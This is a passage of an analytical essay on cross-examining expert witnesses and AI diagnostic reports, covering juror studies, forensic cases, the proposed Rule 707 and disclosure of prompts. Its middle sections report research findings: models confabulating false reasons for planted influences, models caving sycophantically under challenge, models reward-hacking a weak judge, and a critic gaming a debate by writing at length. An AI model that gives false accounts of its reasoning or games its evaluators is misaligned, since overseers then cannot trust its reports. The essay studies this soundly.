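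Whenever the prosecution called an expert, jurors became more sceptical of all the expert testimony and convicted more often. It made no difference whether the defence expert's research was good or whether the prosecution expert discussed its methods. Kovera, in *Expert Evidence*, attributes this to mental shortcuts. Jurors who hear experts disagree tend to conclude that both are hired guns, or that scientists have not reached a consensus.

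How the second expert presents the criticism may matter. In a later experiment that Kovera describes, an opposing expert did help jurors judge the evidence when he used a visual demonstration to explain the study's flaws and why they undermined its conclusion. The defence's radiologist could similarly enlarge the film and trace the nodule's edge in front of the jury.

Hans describes other experiments in which opposing experts had more effect. In one, a defence expert neutralised the prosecution's fingerprint evidence by saying either that the print was too poor to judge or that it excluded the defendant. Testimony about the method and its error rates was less effective. This suggests that jurors respond more to a rival conclusion about the evidence in the case than to criticism of a whole field. But such testimony could perhaps neutralise a correct match as well as a mistaken one.

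Real jurors may also take the science more seriously than these experiments suggest. Hans cites Shari Seidman Diamond and colleagues' study of 50 civil trials in Arizona, where jurors may question witnesses. The jurors asked experts 257 questions. Only 5.8% were about credentials or experience, while a third were about causation. These jurors were clearly trying to understand the evidence, though their questions do not show that they succeeded.

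### Would better lawyers do better?

Defenders of cross-examination can reply, with good evidence, that many of these failures were due to lawyers and budgets rather than to cross-examination itself. Garrett and Neufeld note that courts routinely refuse to pay for defence experts, and a lawyer without one may not know what to ask. Hans describes an asbestos trial in which the workers' expert said that their lung disease was progressive. The defence called nobody to explain that the disease's course varies, so the jury awarded damages on the assumption that every worker would become as ill as the worst affected.

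Training matters as well as money. Kovera and two colleagues asked lawyers how they would respond to an expert's study. Some lawyers read about a sound study and others about one with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. Regardless of the study's quality, 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude the testimony. They rarely planned to question the study's design, and they were as likely to do so when it was sound as when it was flawed. *How to cross-examine forensic scientists* (Edmond, Martire and colleagues, 2014) is a guide meant to fill this gap. It gives lawyers examples for exploring how much weight a forensic comparison deserves.

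However, good preparation is not always enough. In 2015 a defendant known as JP challenged fingerprint evidence in an Australian children's court. Edmond and colleagues describe the case as the first sustained attack on such evidence in an Australian criminal trial, more than a century after courts began to use it. The lawyer had prepared well and asked about error rates, bias and whether a second examiner had checked the match without knowing the first one's conclusion.

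According to Edmond and colleagues, the examiner's testimony was exaggerated and took too little account of scientific research, but the challenge to it failed before the magistrate and on appeal. This does not show that the fingerprint was someone else's, and they accept that one unusual case may not be representative. But a failure to ask the right questions does not explain the result in JP's case, or in Chorn and Kovera's experiment, where researchers wrote the questions and the witness conceded the point.

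Edmond and colleagues also ask why a defendant's guilt or innocence should depend on his lawyer's tactics. Poor tactics are hard to correct afterwards. *A Case for Conceptualising Science Literacy for Lawyers*, a study of court decisions that cite the National Academies' reports on forensic science, found that courts defer to lawyers' strategic decisions, particularly about cross-examination.

More money and training would probably help most in cases like Dotson's, where a lawyer can expose the error by revealing a missing fact. The smooth edge in the invented lawsuit is similar, because jurors can see it once someone enlarges the film. Hindsight is harder to deal with, because even after the radiologist admits that she knew about the tumour, jurors still have to decide how much less they should trust her.

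### Careful reports and lasting transcripts

Cross-examination might also prevent mistakes before trial. An expert who expects hard questions has a reason to check her work and drop claims she cannot defend. Tetlock's experiments make this plausible, at least for experts who have not yet taken a position. If so, studies of trials will miss much of the benefit, because the mistakes never reach the jury.

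There is little direct evidence that the prospect of cross-examination makes experts more careful. *Model forensic science* (Edmond, Found and colleagues, 2016) adapted the lawyers' guide for forensic practitioners after the guide had attracted their interest. That suggests some experts want to be ready for such questions, but not that their reports have improved. In the hair cases, according to the Death Penalty Information Center, FBI experts routinely made the evidence sound stronger in court than it had in their written reports. The prospect of questioning may have helped to keep the reports cautious, but it did not stop the experts from going beyond them in court. Experts also gain less by doing research well if most lawyers attack sound and flawed research alike.

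The best-supported defence is that trials leave a record. Garrett and Neufeld could identify invalid testimony decades later because court reporters had transcribed it, and the FBI's reviewers also relied on transcripts. An appeal court can use transcripts sooner. In 1988 an Oklahoma court reversed Curtis McCarty's murder conviction, partly because an analyst had given an opinion she admitted she was not qualified to give. But a second jury convicted him the following year, and he was not cleared until 2007.

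Much of this value comes from recording testimony rather than from cross-examination, since a transcript also preserves the answers to friendly questions. Close questioning adds something by making the witness commit to a definite answer. At Drew Whitley's murder trial, a laboratory manager testified after comparing his hair with hair fragments from a stocking mask. The judge asked her to confirm that she could not say the hair belonged to Whitley, and she did. In his closing speech, the prosecutor told the jury that she had no doubt the hairs were Whitley's.

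The defence lawyer objected at once. The judge told the jurors that he remembered her saying she could not identify the hairs, but that they should rely on their own memories, and they convicted Whitley. The transcript shows that the prosecutor was wrong.

A record helps only if it survives and someone reads it. Garrett and Neufeld could not obtain 14 of the transcripts they wanted because the transcripts had never been prepared, had gone missing or were in sealed cases. Crime laboratories did not routinely review what their analysts said in court. The transcripts also could not show what analysts had left out. In 13 of the cases, only later investigations or lawsuits revealed that someone had concealed forensic evidence. When a defendant pleaded guilty, as most do, there was no testimony to check, and the FBI's reviewers had only the laboratory report.

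## Does questioning expose mistaken models?

A lawyer can also type questions into the diagnostic system and treat its replies as evidence, rather than changing the input and comparing verdicts as the tester did with her 400 films. The replies help him only if they are true or if he can tell when they are false.

Suppose the software still has the March film and its own report, and the lawyer asks it the questions he prepared for the radiologist.

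| Question | Does it make sense for a model? | Where to find the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did you know where the tumour later appeared? | Yes, if it means that the input revealed this | The saved input, including the file name |
| Why did you tell a jury the opposite two years ago? | Only about earlier reports, which the model does not remember | The hospital's file of reports, with version numbers |
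| Did you ask for older films? | Yes | The saved input |
| Has anyone tested how often you see nodules that aren't there? | Yes, but it is really a question for the vendor | Test results |
| Did you enlarge the image? | Yes | The software's log |
| Good radiologists sometimes miss nodules like this, don't they? | Yes, but a "yes" commits nobody | The medical literature |

Most of the questions make sense, but the lawyer can answer them better from a record. If the file name was "missed nodule", a denial from the model doesn't matter.

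No ordinary record shows why the model called the edge irregular. When he asks, the model generates a reply from the film, the report, and his question. It can use the numbers it computed for the earlier text, so its answer could be accurate. But it can also generate a textbook explanation that had nothing to do with the result.

### Asking a model why it gave an answer

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested such explanations by planting the reason. They asked three open-weight models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein normally appeared more than 99% of the time. The researchers then inserted a sentence ruling him out at the start of the model's trace, and the model continued as if it had written the sentence. Some sentences gave a plausible reason, such as that pseudo-scientific groups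 had co-opted his name. Others gave an extreme one, that the model hated humans. The researchers then asked the model why Einstein was missing.

They used 50 such questions and ran each 100 times per model with each kind of reason:

| Model | Kept the item: extreme reason | Kept the item: plausible reason | Admitted the extreme reason | Admitted the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
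| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The planted sentences usually changed the list, but the models rarely gave the extreme reason when asked. They generated other explanations, such as having wanted a variety of scientific fields.

Some of the admission rates may be too low because Hao and colleagues appear to have asked the follow-up question about all 30,000 lists, including those that still contained Einstein. After a plausible reason, R1 kept Einstein in 43.6% of lists and omitted him from the other 56.4%. If all its admissions came from the lists that omitted him, it admitted the reason in about 63% of those (35.3/56.4). The same correction raises its rate for extreme reasons only to about 7%.

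Training against hateful language may partly explain why models did not repeat the extreme reasons. Hao and colleagues also found strong activity in patterns associated with deception and sycophancy while the models generated their false explanations, though this does not establish an intention to deceive. When asked, the models usually gave a different reason from the one planted in the trace, which anyone reading the trace would have found.

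In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) altered the numbers inside the network instead of the trace. For example, the prompt asked for a haiku about a cellphone, but the alteration pushed the model towards quarks. When Ou told six open models to quote their request word for word, they gave the planted topic in 47 of 48 model-topic combinations. Adding a warning that named the real topic hardly helped. In 46% of one model's traces after that warning, the model falsely explained the conflict by saying that the user had made a mistake or changed the request.

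Nobody would normally interfere with a hospital's system like this, and the models were fairly small. But the result is a reason for caution when confronting a model with a contradiction, because the model may explain it away. Anyone who had kept the original prompt could see that the explanation was false.

### Choosing which step to attack

A trace can run to hundreds of steps, so a questioner has to guess which ones mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text is a good guide. They defined a step's importance as its advantage, meaning how much it raises the chance that the model ends with the answer it actually gave:

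Advantage = P(answer | trace including the step) − P(answer | trace before the step)

They estimated these chances by having the model continue from each point 50 times. In one geometry problem, the model suggested that there might be an error in the problem's set-up, which changed nothing. In a later step, it suggested an error in the coordinates of point A, which uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. A reader would have had little reason to single out the later suggestion.

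In the main test, only 1.8% of steps clearly mattered. Du and colleagues asked other models to find these steps, and the best scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements. Models trained for the task did better, mainly on wrong answers. Of the 0.5% of steps that the stronger trained models ranked highest, 55% to 60% mattered when the final answer was wrong, but only 8% to 16% when it was right.

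This is somewhat encouraging for a cross-examiner, who is looking for wrong answers. But some of the success may come from an easy cue, because the important step in a wrong answer was often the one that stated the answer. The traces came from small models solving math problems, and the readers were also models, so a doctor might do better or worse with the AI report.

A step can be logically necessary even if it has no measured advantage, since the model might have worked it out anyway. So if the lawyer shows that a step is false, he damages the report's justification, even if he cannot show that the step affected the answer.

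### When the model backs down

Ralph Losey, a lawyer who writes about legal technology, recommends cross-examining AI before relying on it. In an example from his *Cross-Examine Your AI*, a model's first answer is that paragraph 14 of a contract controls termination. After the lawyer asks for the exact wording and any amendments, the model's next answer reverses the first. Losey counts this as an error avoided and writes that AI "becomes accurate under pressure". His examples are hypothetical, and measured results are less reassuring.

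A model that changes its answer may have found a mistake, or it may have given in to the user when it was right, which is a form of sycophancy. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites Laban and colleagues' finding that models reversed about 46% of their answers when asked "are you sure?", and that accuracy fell by 17% on average.

More recent models differ greatly. *Certainty robustness* (2026) reports what happened when researchers asked the same question of several models:

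| Model | Correct before | Correct after | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 72 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 2 | 7 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 73 | 79 | 6 | 12 |

When questioned, GPT-5.2 changed between a right and a wrong answer 78 times, and 72 of those changes were from right to wrong. Treating a change as an admission of error would therefore usually have been a mistake. Gemini 3 Pro made only nine such changes, and seven were from wrong to right.

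*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) found that the length allowed for the reply also matters. Lee told four small open models, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One of them, Qwen3-4B, dropped 8.4% of its right answers and fixed 12.3% of its wrong ones when limited to 96 tokens. With up to 1,024 tokens, it dropped 13.6% and fixed 43.2%.

Let *a* be the model's accuracy before the challenge, *k* the share of right answers it drops, and *c* the share of wrong answers it fixes. Then:

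Change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

Challenging the model therefore helps only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). A lawyer who has seen the model change its answer wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that the first answer was wrong. Leaving aside changes from one wrong answer to another, this is:

P(first answer wrong | changed) = (1 − *a*)*c* / [(1 − *a*)*c* + *ak*]

Qwen3-4B was right about 66% of the time before the challenge. Among the answers it changed afterward, about 43% had been wrong at first with short replies, and about 62% with long replies. If a diagnostic system were right 95% of the time and changed right and wrong answers at the same rates as Qwen3-4B with long replies, only 14% of the changed answers would have been wrong at first, because the system would start with more right answers that it could change.

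Those rates may differ on other questions, however. On an easier set, where Qwen3-4B was right 85.9% of the time, it dropped only 3.6% of its right answers and fixed 49.6% of its wrong ones. The first answer was wrong in about 69% of those changes. A lawyer would need to know how this system responds to challenges on films for which doctors have since established the correct reading.

How he words the question matters too. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar et al., 2026) examined 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objected was largely absent before the training that turns a model into an assistant, but appeared in every version after it. When the objection named an alternative, most of the later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. "The edge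 is smooth, isn't it?" also names an alternative. Leading questions like this are standard in cross-examination, but they are probably a poor way to find out whether a model is wrong.

A model can concede to the user and still keep its answer. One of Lee's models, OLMo-2 7B, began 80% of its replies by conceding, yet it dropped only 19.7% of its right answers. Keeping an answer also does not show that the answer is right. When Lee made the same model respond to the challenge without any reasoning, it kept every answer, right or wrong.

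An expert witness is more likely to have the opposite fault. Tetlock's experiments suggest that having to answer for a position she has already taken will lead her to defend it. If she does concede a point against her own side, jurors have reason to take it seriously because she has something to lose by conceding, whereas a model loses nothing by agreeing with the lawyer.

### Letting models question each other

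Instead of questioning the model himself, the lawyer could have another model do it. In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues had one language model cross-examine another about its factual claims, expecting false claims to lead to contradictions. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues had proposed a more adversarial method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge, either a person or a model, decides between them. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it.

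Early results depended on what the judge could see. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) recounts experiments from 2023 and 2024 which found that judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. With human consultants, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In many of these experiments, debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. A 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when the judge could see everything, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

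Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both methods on laypeople without hiding a text. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while others questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements. Among those who read a debate, the share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who questioned the single copy, it went from 51.25% to 48.75%, not a significant change.

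Consultancy is the closest match to a juror questioning the AI report alone, and its result suggests that the juror would gain little. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing and ended only modestly above it, so a juror should not expect too much from debate either. Group discussion afterwards did not help, although it did in Salerno's mock juries.

When models acted as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could have been due to chance.

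Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a possible explanation for such mixed results. In their debates, one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, another could criticise it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and had no significant effect in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism. Where debate didn't help, the judge tended to summarise the criticism as testimony instead of testing it.

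Elasky and colleagues found that one independent critique provided most of the benefit and further rounds of argument added almost nothing. In a preliminary test, letting the judge ask questions had no significant effect on accuracy. Their explanation is still tentative because it rests on only five combinations. If it holds for people, a second opinion on the film would help the jury more than questioning the first system for longer, provided someone checked the second opinion too.

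Debate can also affect how a model learns. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model gradually learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. But the researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words because, without a limit, it learned to win almost every time by writing at length, whether or not the solution was wrong.

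### Training a model to describe itself

Questioning a model would be more useful if its account of itself were reliable. Plunkett and colleagues showed that training can make such accounts more reliable, at least for simple choices.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that calls for training models to be self-consistent, want developers to make this a general aim. Ordinary training scores each answer separately. They propose also scoring sets of answers by how well they fit together, using a function φ that is higher when the answers are consistent:

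Aim: make φ(*x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂) high on average

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are related inputs, and *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the model's answers. For sycophancy, the inputs could be the same question from two users with different opinions, and φ would be 0 if the answers agreed and −1 if they did not. For self-description, one input could be the question "Would you have recommended a CT scan if the edge had been smooth?" and the other could be the film with the edge smoothed. Training would penalise the model if its prediction on the first input did not match its recommendation on the second.

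Training can remove such a mismatch by changing either the model's description or its behaviour. Changing the description would help jurors more, because they want to know what led to a report that already exists.

Consistency does not guarantee accuracy. A model would be perfectly consistent if it recommended a scan for every film and predicted that it would. Pres and colleagues therefore want to keep the ordinary training as well. They also cite evidence that consistency training can increase sycophancy in some experimental models. A model can only learn to report the influences that someone included in training. If nobody varied the file name, the model might accurately describe the effect of the edge but leave out the effect of the file name.

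### When a source answers too well

The outsider also has to judge the replies, and a model can be very convincing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people in 18,978 text conversations. On British policy questions, the AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 percentage points further than debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI system raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser by about 7 pence.

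The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of human messages, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate information they heard, with a correlation of 0.05.

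*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier experiment, found that the most persuasive set-ups produced 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages across all set-ups were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. This works out to between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation with the most persuasive set-ups, compared with about one on average.

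These studies measured opinions about policy and giving to charity, and the researchers told the systems to persuade. A diagnostic system might have no such instruction, and a juror might be more careful than a volunteer in a chat. Most of the effect on opinions also faded within months, though a jury may reach its verdict long before then. Still, the results undermine one cue Goldman thought a novice might use: how well each expert answers objections. A system that meets every objection with several more factual claims will look like the better expert, even if the claims are wrong.

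Experience does not necessarily make people more careful. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with an assistant that was always right, right half the time or always wrong. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the good assistant's advice 67% of the time, compared with 21% for the bad one. Without that feedback, which jurors also lack, the assistant that was always wrong still persuaded people 48% of the time, no less often than the one that was always right (38%). Conversations were also more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer, so questioning the system could leave a juror more convinced by a mistake.

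### Questions with answers someone can check

Losey's advice does not depend only on the model's replies. He also tells lawyers to read every case the model cites and check every quotation. Questioning makes this easier by getting the model to name a source, a date or an assumption that the lawyer can look up. It works well on three kinds of failure:

- **Contradictions:** the report gives the nodule's width as 14 millimetres, and a later reply gives it as 9. At least one must be wrong, though the lawyer still has to measure the film to find out which.
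- **Invented sources:** the model cites a guideline that does not exist, or that does not recommend a scan for a nodule of this size.
- **Missing premises:** when the lawyer asks what the recommendation assumes, the model lists the absence of older films, and the hospital turns out to have one from ten years earlier.

Zhang and colleagues count such a check as evidence for accepting a claim only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model responds. For example, someone checking that a conference timetable has no clashes can pick one of its *J* requirements at random and compare it with the records. If there is a clash, this has at least a 1 in *J* chance of finding it. Asking the model to explain the timetable may suggest what to check next, but it does not count as evidence.

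The lawyer could do the same with the report's sources. Suppose it cites 20 passages from the medical literature and has invented 4 of them. If he picks 5 at random and looks them up, the chance that he finds at least one invention is:

1 − (16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18 × 13/17 × 12/16) ≈ 72%

He has to choose the passages himself, because the model might supply only genuine ones. Zhang and colleagues also allow for human error in the checks, which would lower the figure if he misread a passage.

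Checks like these would not reveal that the file name affected the report, because every source could be genuine and every reply consistent. They would also miss a mistake the model repeats. If the system has misread a smooth edge as irregular, the lawyer may get the same description however he asks, so someone who can read an X-ray will have to look at the film.

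## What outsiders can obtain, and who pays, when a machine gave the reasons

Most of the defence lawyer's useful questions about the AI report lead to a record, such as the film, the saved input or the software's log. He can use those records only if somebody kept them and the law lets him have them. American evidence law developed around people who could answer questions in court, and judges have often had trouble applying it to machines.

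In 2003, officers near the Mexican border arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado for re-entering the United States after deportation. He said they had seized him on the Mexican side. An officer had entered satellite coordinates into Google Earth, which placed a labelled digital tack north of the border. A federal appeals court accepted that a tack placed by a person would be "classic hearsay", an out-of-court statement offered as true. But a program had placed this one, so the court treated it more like physical evidence, which a party need only authenticate by showing that it is what the party claims.

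### What can go wrong inside a witness or a machine

Andrea Roth, in *Machine Testimony* (2017), uses this case to argue that some machines are sources whose credibility is at issue, as a person's is. Lawyers traditionally list four dangers in relying on what someone said out of court. Roth sets beside them a list of "black box" dangers. The examples from the lawsuit are invented:

| Danger with a person | Nearest danger with a machine | Example |
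|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | Its design leads it to produce falsehoods | The vendor has tuned the system to report doubtful nodules as definite |
| Ambiguity | Its output is imprecise or unclear | The report calls a nodule "probable" without defining the word |
| Misperception | It analyses the facts wrongly | The system mistakes the shadow of a rib for a nodule |
| Loss of memory | None | |

Roth disagrees with the courts and scholars who have treated the programmer as the real speaker, because a machine's output depends on designers, operators and the machine itself, much as an expert's opinion depends on her teachers and colleagues as well as herself. Calling the programmer to court may therefore be unnecessary or, with some machines, not enough.

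Roth also opposes a broad ban on risky machines, partly because courts turned to machines to escape human weaknesses. The proposed substitutes for cross-examination are:

- rules for designing, testing and operating the machine, which could include building competing assumptions into the software
- access before trial, so that opponents can try other inputs, much as they would put hypothetical questions to an expert
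- disclosure of source code where it is needed, and of the machine's earlier outputs
- a reliability check by the judge
- ways to impeach the machine or test it in the courtroom
- instructions to the jury, and in some cases a requirement for supporting evidence

Access to a running language model is probably more useful than access to its source code, because the model's weights mostly determine its answers.

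Edward Cheng and Alexander Nunn proposed in 2019 that courts test the process that produced a piece of evidence instead of looking for a person to question. This approach suits the diagnostic system, which a tester can run on thousands of films. But the line between persons and processes is not sharp. A person chose the AI report's prompt and file name, and researchers can test a radiologist by giving her unlabelled films. Roth suggests that separating credibility tests from the courtroom could improve the law on human testimony too.

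### The long wait for Rule 707

If the radiologist relied on the AI report to reach her opinion, the judge would examine that reliance under Rule 702. The rule does not clearly cover the report if the patient's lawyer instead offers it through the assistant who uploaded the film and knows nothing about how the system works.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would close this gap. If a machine's output would count as expert testimony coming from a person, it would have to meet the same reliability requirements. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes the drafters' example of a malpractice case in which an AI diagnostic report concludes that a doctor missed a diagnosis. That case is very like the invented lawsuit. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 on 2 May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting.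 The public could comment from August 2025 until 16 February 2026.

Of the 59 written comments described in Judge Jesse Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), 3 supported the proposed rule without reservation, 27 supported it with revisions and 27 opposed it. Many critics objected to the phrase "machine-generated evidence", which the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) pointed out would literally cover a computer printout. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing rules on experts already handle sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). That is a good objection when an expert testifies, but the rule was proposed for cases without an expert witness.

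Others feared the rule would encourage lawyers to offer AI evidence without an expert. Roth replied in a comment letter that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

The committee met on 7 May 2026 and decided not to advance the rule. According to the minutes attached to Furman's report, the Justice Department's representative said it would rather have no Rule 707. In the department's view, trial judges can already demand an expert, and the problem of litigants offering AI evidence without one has not yet appeared in court. A federal public defender answered that her colleagues were already seeing it. She distinguished software that only copies a phone's contents from an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns and relationships, the sort of analysis an expert would normally do.

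Published decisions can help settle the part of this dispute that is about numbers. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* surveys federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 on a related rule, which lets a party authenticate a process's output by showing that the process is accurate. But counting opinions will miss AI evidence that nobody challenged, and a defendant who cannot afford an expert is less likely to challenge it.

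The committee reported its decision to its parent body, which met on 3 and 4 June, and planned to discuss a redraft with technical experts and trial lawyers in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that no version could take effect for more than three years. By autumn, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project amid disputes over burdens on litigators and the definition of AI.

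The committee has also kept a separate draft rule on deepfakes in reserve. *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta have warned courts about the problem, but that only 15 of 931 judges who answered a survey had seen evidence challenged as a deepfake. Ontario may move faster, since a committee there was drafting civil rules on both subjects and expected to have the text in November, according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026).

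### What the redraft would ask of the AI report

The committee considered three versions of Rule 707 in May. One would always require an expert to establish that the output was reliable, and another would also require an expert at trial. Members preferred the third, a middle version that would ordinarily require the side offering the output to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

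In a draft note to judges, the committee listed what they would usually consider. Applied to the AI report, their questions would include:

- Did the training data represent patients like this one?
- Has anyone validated the system in similar circumstances?
- What records does the system keep or delete, and can anyone reproduce the report?
- Have evaluators independent of the vendor tested the system, and can they and the defence get access to it?
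- Has the defence received information comparable to what a human expert would have to disclose?

The committee also said that when nobody can explain a system, the judge should usually find that the method has not been shown to be reliable. The side offering the output may overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and show, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate.

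None of these questions is about whether the printed reasoning is faithful. The omission is defensible because a judge can assess a system's accuracy without trusting its trace. But a judge may mistake a fluent trace for the explanation the rule requires.

A low error rate also needs explaining. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system finds 95% of visible nodules and wrongly reports one on 5% of films that have none. If 5% of the films it reads contain a nodule, the chance that a reported nodule is real is:

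(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 50%

If half of the films contain one, as might be true of patients who later developed a tumour in the same place, the chance is 95%. So the same validation study could support a report that is right half the time or one that is right 19 times out of 20. A juror who had the study but no expert to explain it could easily take the wrong figure from it.

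The preferred version would allow that. The expert might persuade the judge, perhaps through a written statement, and never appear before the jury. The committee acknowledged that it is a concern that machines cannot be cross-examined, and suggested that judges warn jurors not to assume evidence is reliable because a machine produced it. The defence could still call its own expert or show the jury inconsistent outputs from the same system, if it could get them.

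### Asking for the prompts

While the rule is pending, lawyers are using existing discovery rules to find out how experts use AI. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*, an environmental group hired the historian Naomi Oreskes to give an opinion on the history of climate science. She and a research assistant used a commercial AI tool to pick out potentially relevant files from the documents the oil companies handed over. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026) describes the dispute that followed.

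Oreskes had disclosed her use of AI and some search terms in her report. The companies also wanted her prompts, and asked about them at her deposition and afterwards. On 18 May 2026 a magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered the group to produce them. He reasoned that an expert's methodology is "fair ground for discovery", and that how she narrowed down the documents was part of hers. The two sides had agreed to protect experts' notes, drafts and communications, but he found that the agreement did not clearly cover prompts. The order appears to be the first federal decision to require an expert to disclose prompts.

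The group objected on 2 June. It argued that the judge had applied a general relevance test instead of the narrower rule on what experts must disclose, that the companies had never made a formal request, and that the agreement did protect the prompts. The district judge paused the order while considering the objection, which was still pending when Mayer Brown wrote on 10 June. Lawyers elsewhere can therefore cite the order as an argument, but not as settled law.

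Koebler (2026) reports in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* that an expert witness's ChatGPT prompts showed how his report in a Texas lawsuit came about. Victims of an explosion that killed three people at Watson Grinding, a factory in Houston, had sued the manufacturer 3M, among others. Their lawyers found that 3M's expert had used ChatGPT, and they claimed that it had produced more than 80% of his report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. One of his prompts was "Show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion at Watson Grinding".

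In Murrie and Boccaccini's experiment, nothing in an expert's written opinion would have revealed the lawyer's briefing, but in the Texas case the expert's own prompt showed the influence of the side paying him. The prompt does not prove that he had no independent grounds for his opinion, since he might have formed it first and then asked for help arguing it. But the opposing lawyers could read the prompt to him and to the jury.

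Rule 26 keeps the radiologist's conversations with the patient's lawyer mostly private, along with drafts of her report. It might not protect the same thoughts if she typed them into a chatbot. Experts will presumably notice this, and some will write more careful prompts, which might improve their work or merely hide its purpose. Others may go back to the telephone or use a service that keeps no records.

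### Records that may not exist

The defence in the invented lawsuit would want several different records, and each may be missing for its own reason.

| Record | What it could show | Why the defence may not get it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, film and file name | Whether the input gave away the tumour | Nobody saved the input, or the lawyer claims that his preparation is confidential |
| Raw trace | Reasons that the user never saw | The provider showed only a summary, or deleted the trace |
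| Other runs on the same film | Whether the lawyer chose the one helpful report | Nobody kept a list |
| Version and settings | Whether a new test uses the same system | The vendor updated the software without notice |
| Weights | How that version reads altered films | They are a trade secret, or the provider has withdrawn the model |

OpenAI began hiding raw traces with its o1 model in September 2024 and showed users a model-written summary instead. Google and Anthropic introduced summaries for some of their models in 2025. Many open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's R1, generate traces that anyone running the model can read in full. A summary can omit a crucial sentence. If the raw trace includes "The file name refers to a missed nodule", a summary that mentions only the nodule's size and edge would be accurate but incomplete, and would mislead the jury.

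Companies have reason to withhold traces, since rivals can use them to train competing models. OpenAI also argued that it might want to monitor traces for signs of manipulation, which would work only if it did not train the model to make them presentable. A company that expects every customer to read its traces has more reason to polish them, and polished traces may be a poorer guide to how the model reached its answer.

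These are reasons not to publish every trace, but they don't justify keeping one from a court. Judges can order a party to disclose a trade secret under a protective order, which limits who may see it. American courts have disagreed about whether to order disclosure of software that interprets mixed DNA samples. In 2015 a California appeals court refused to make the company that owns one such program, TrueAllele, reveal its source code to a murder defendant. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to TrueAllele's code under a protective order.

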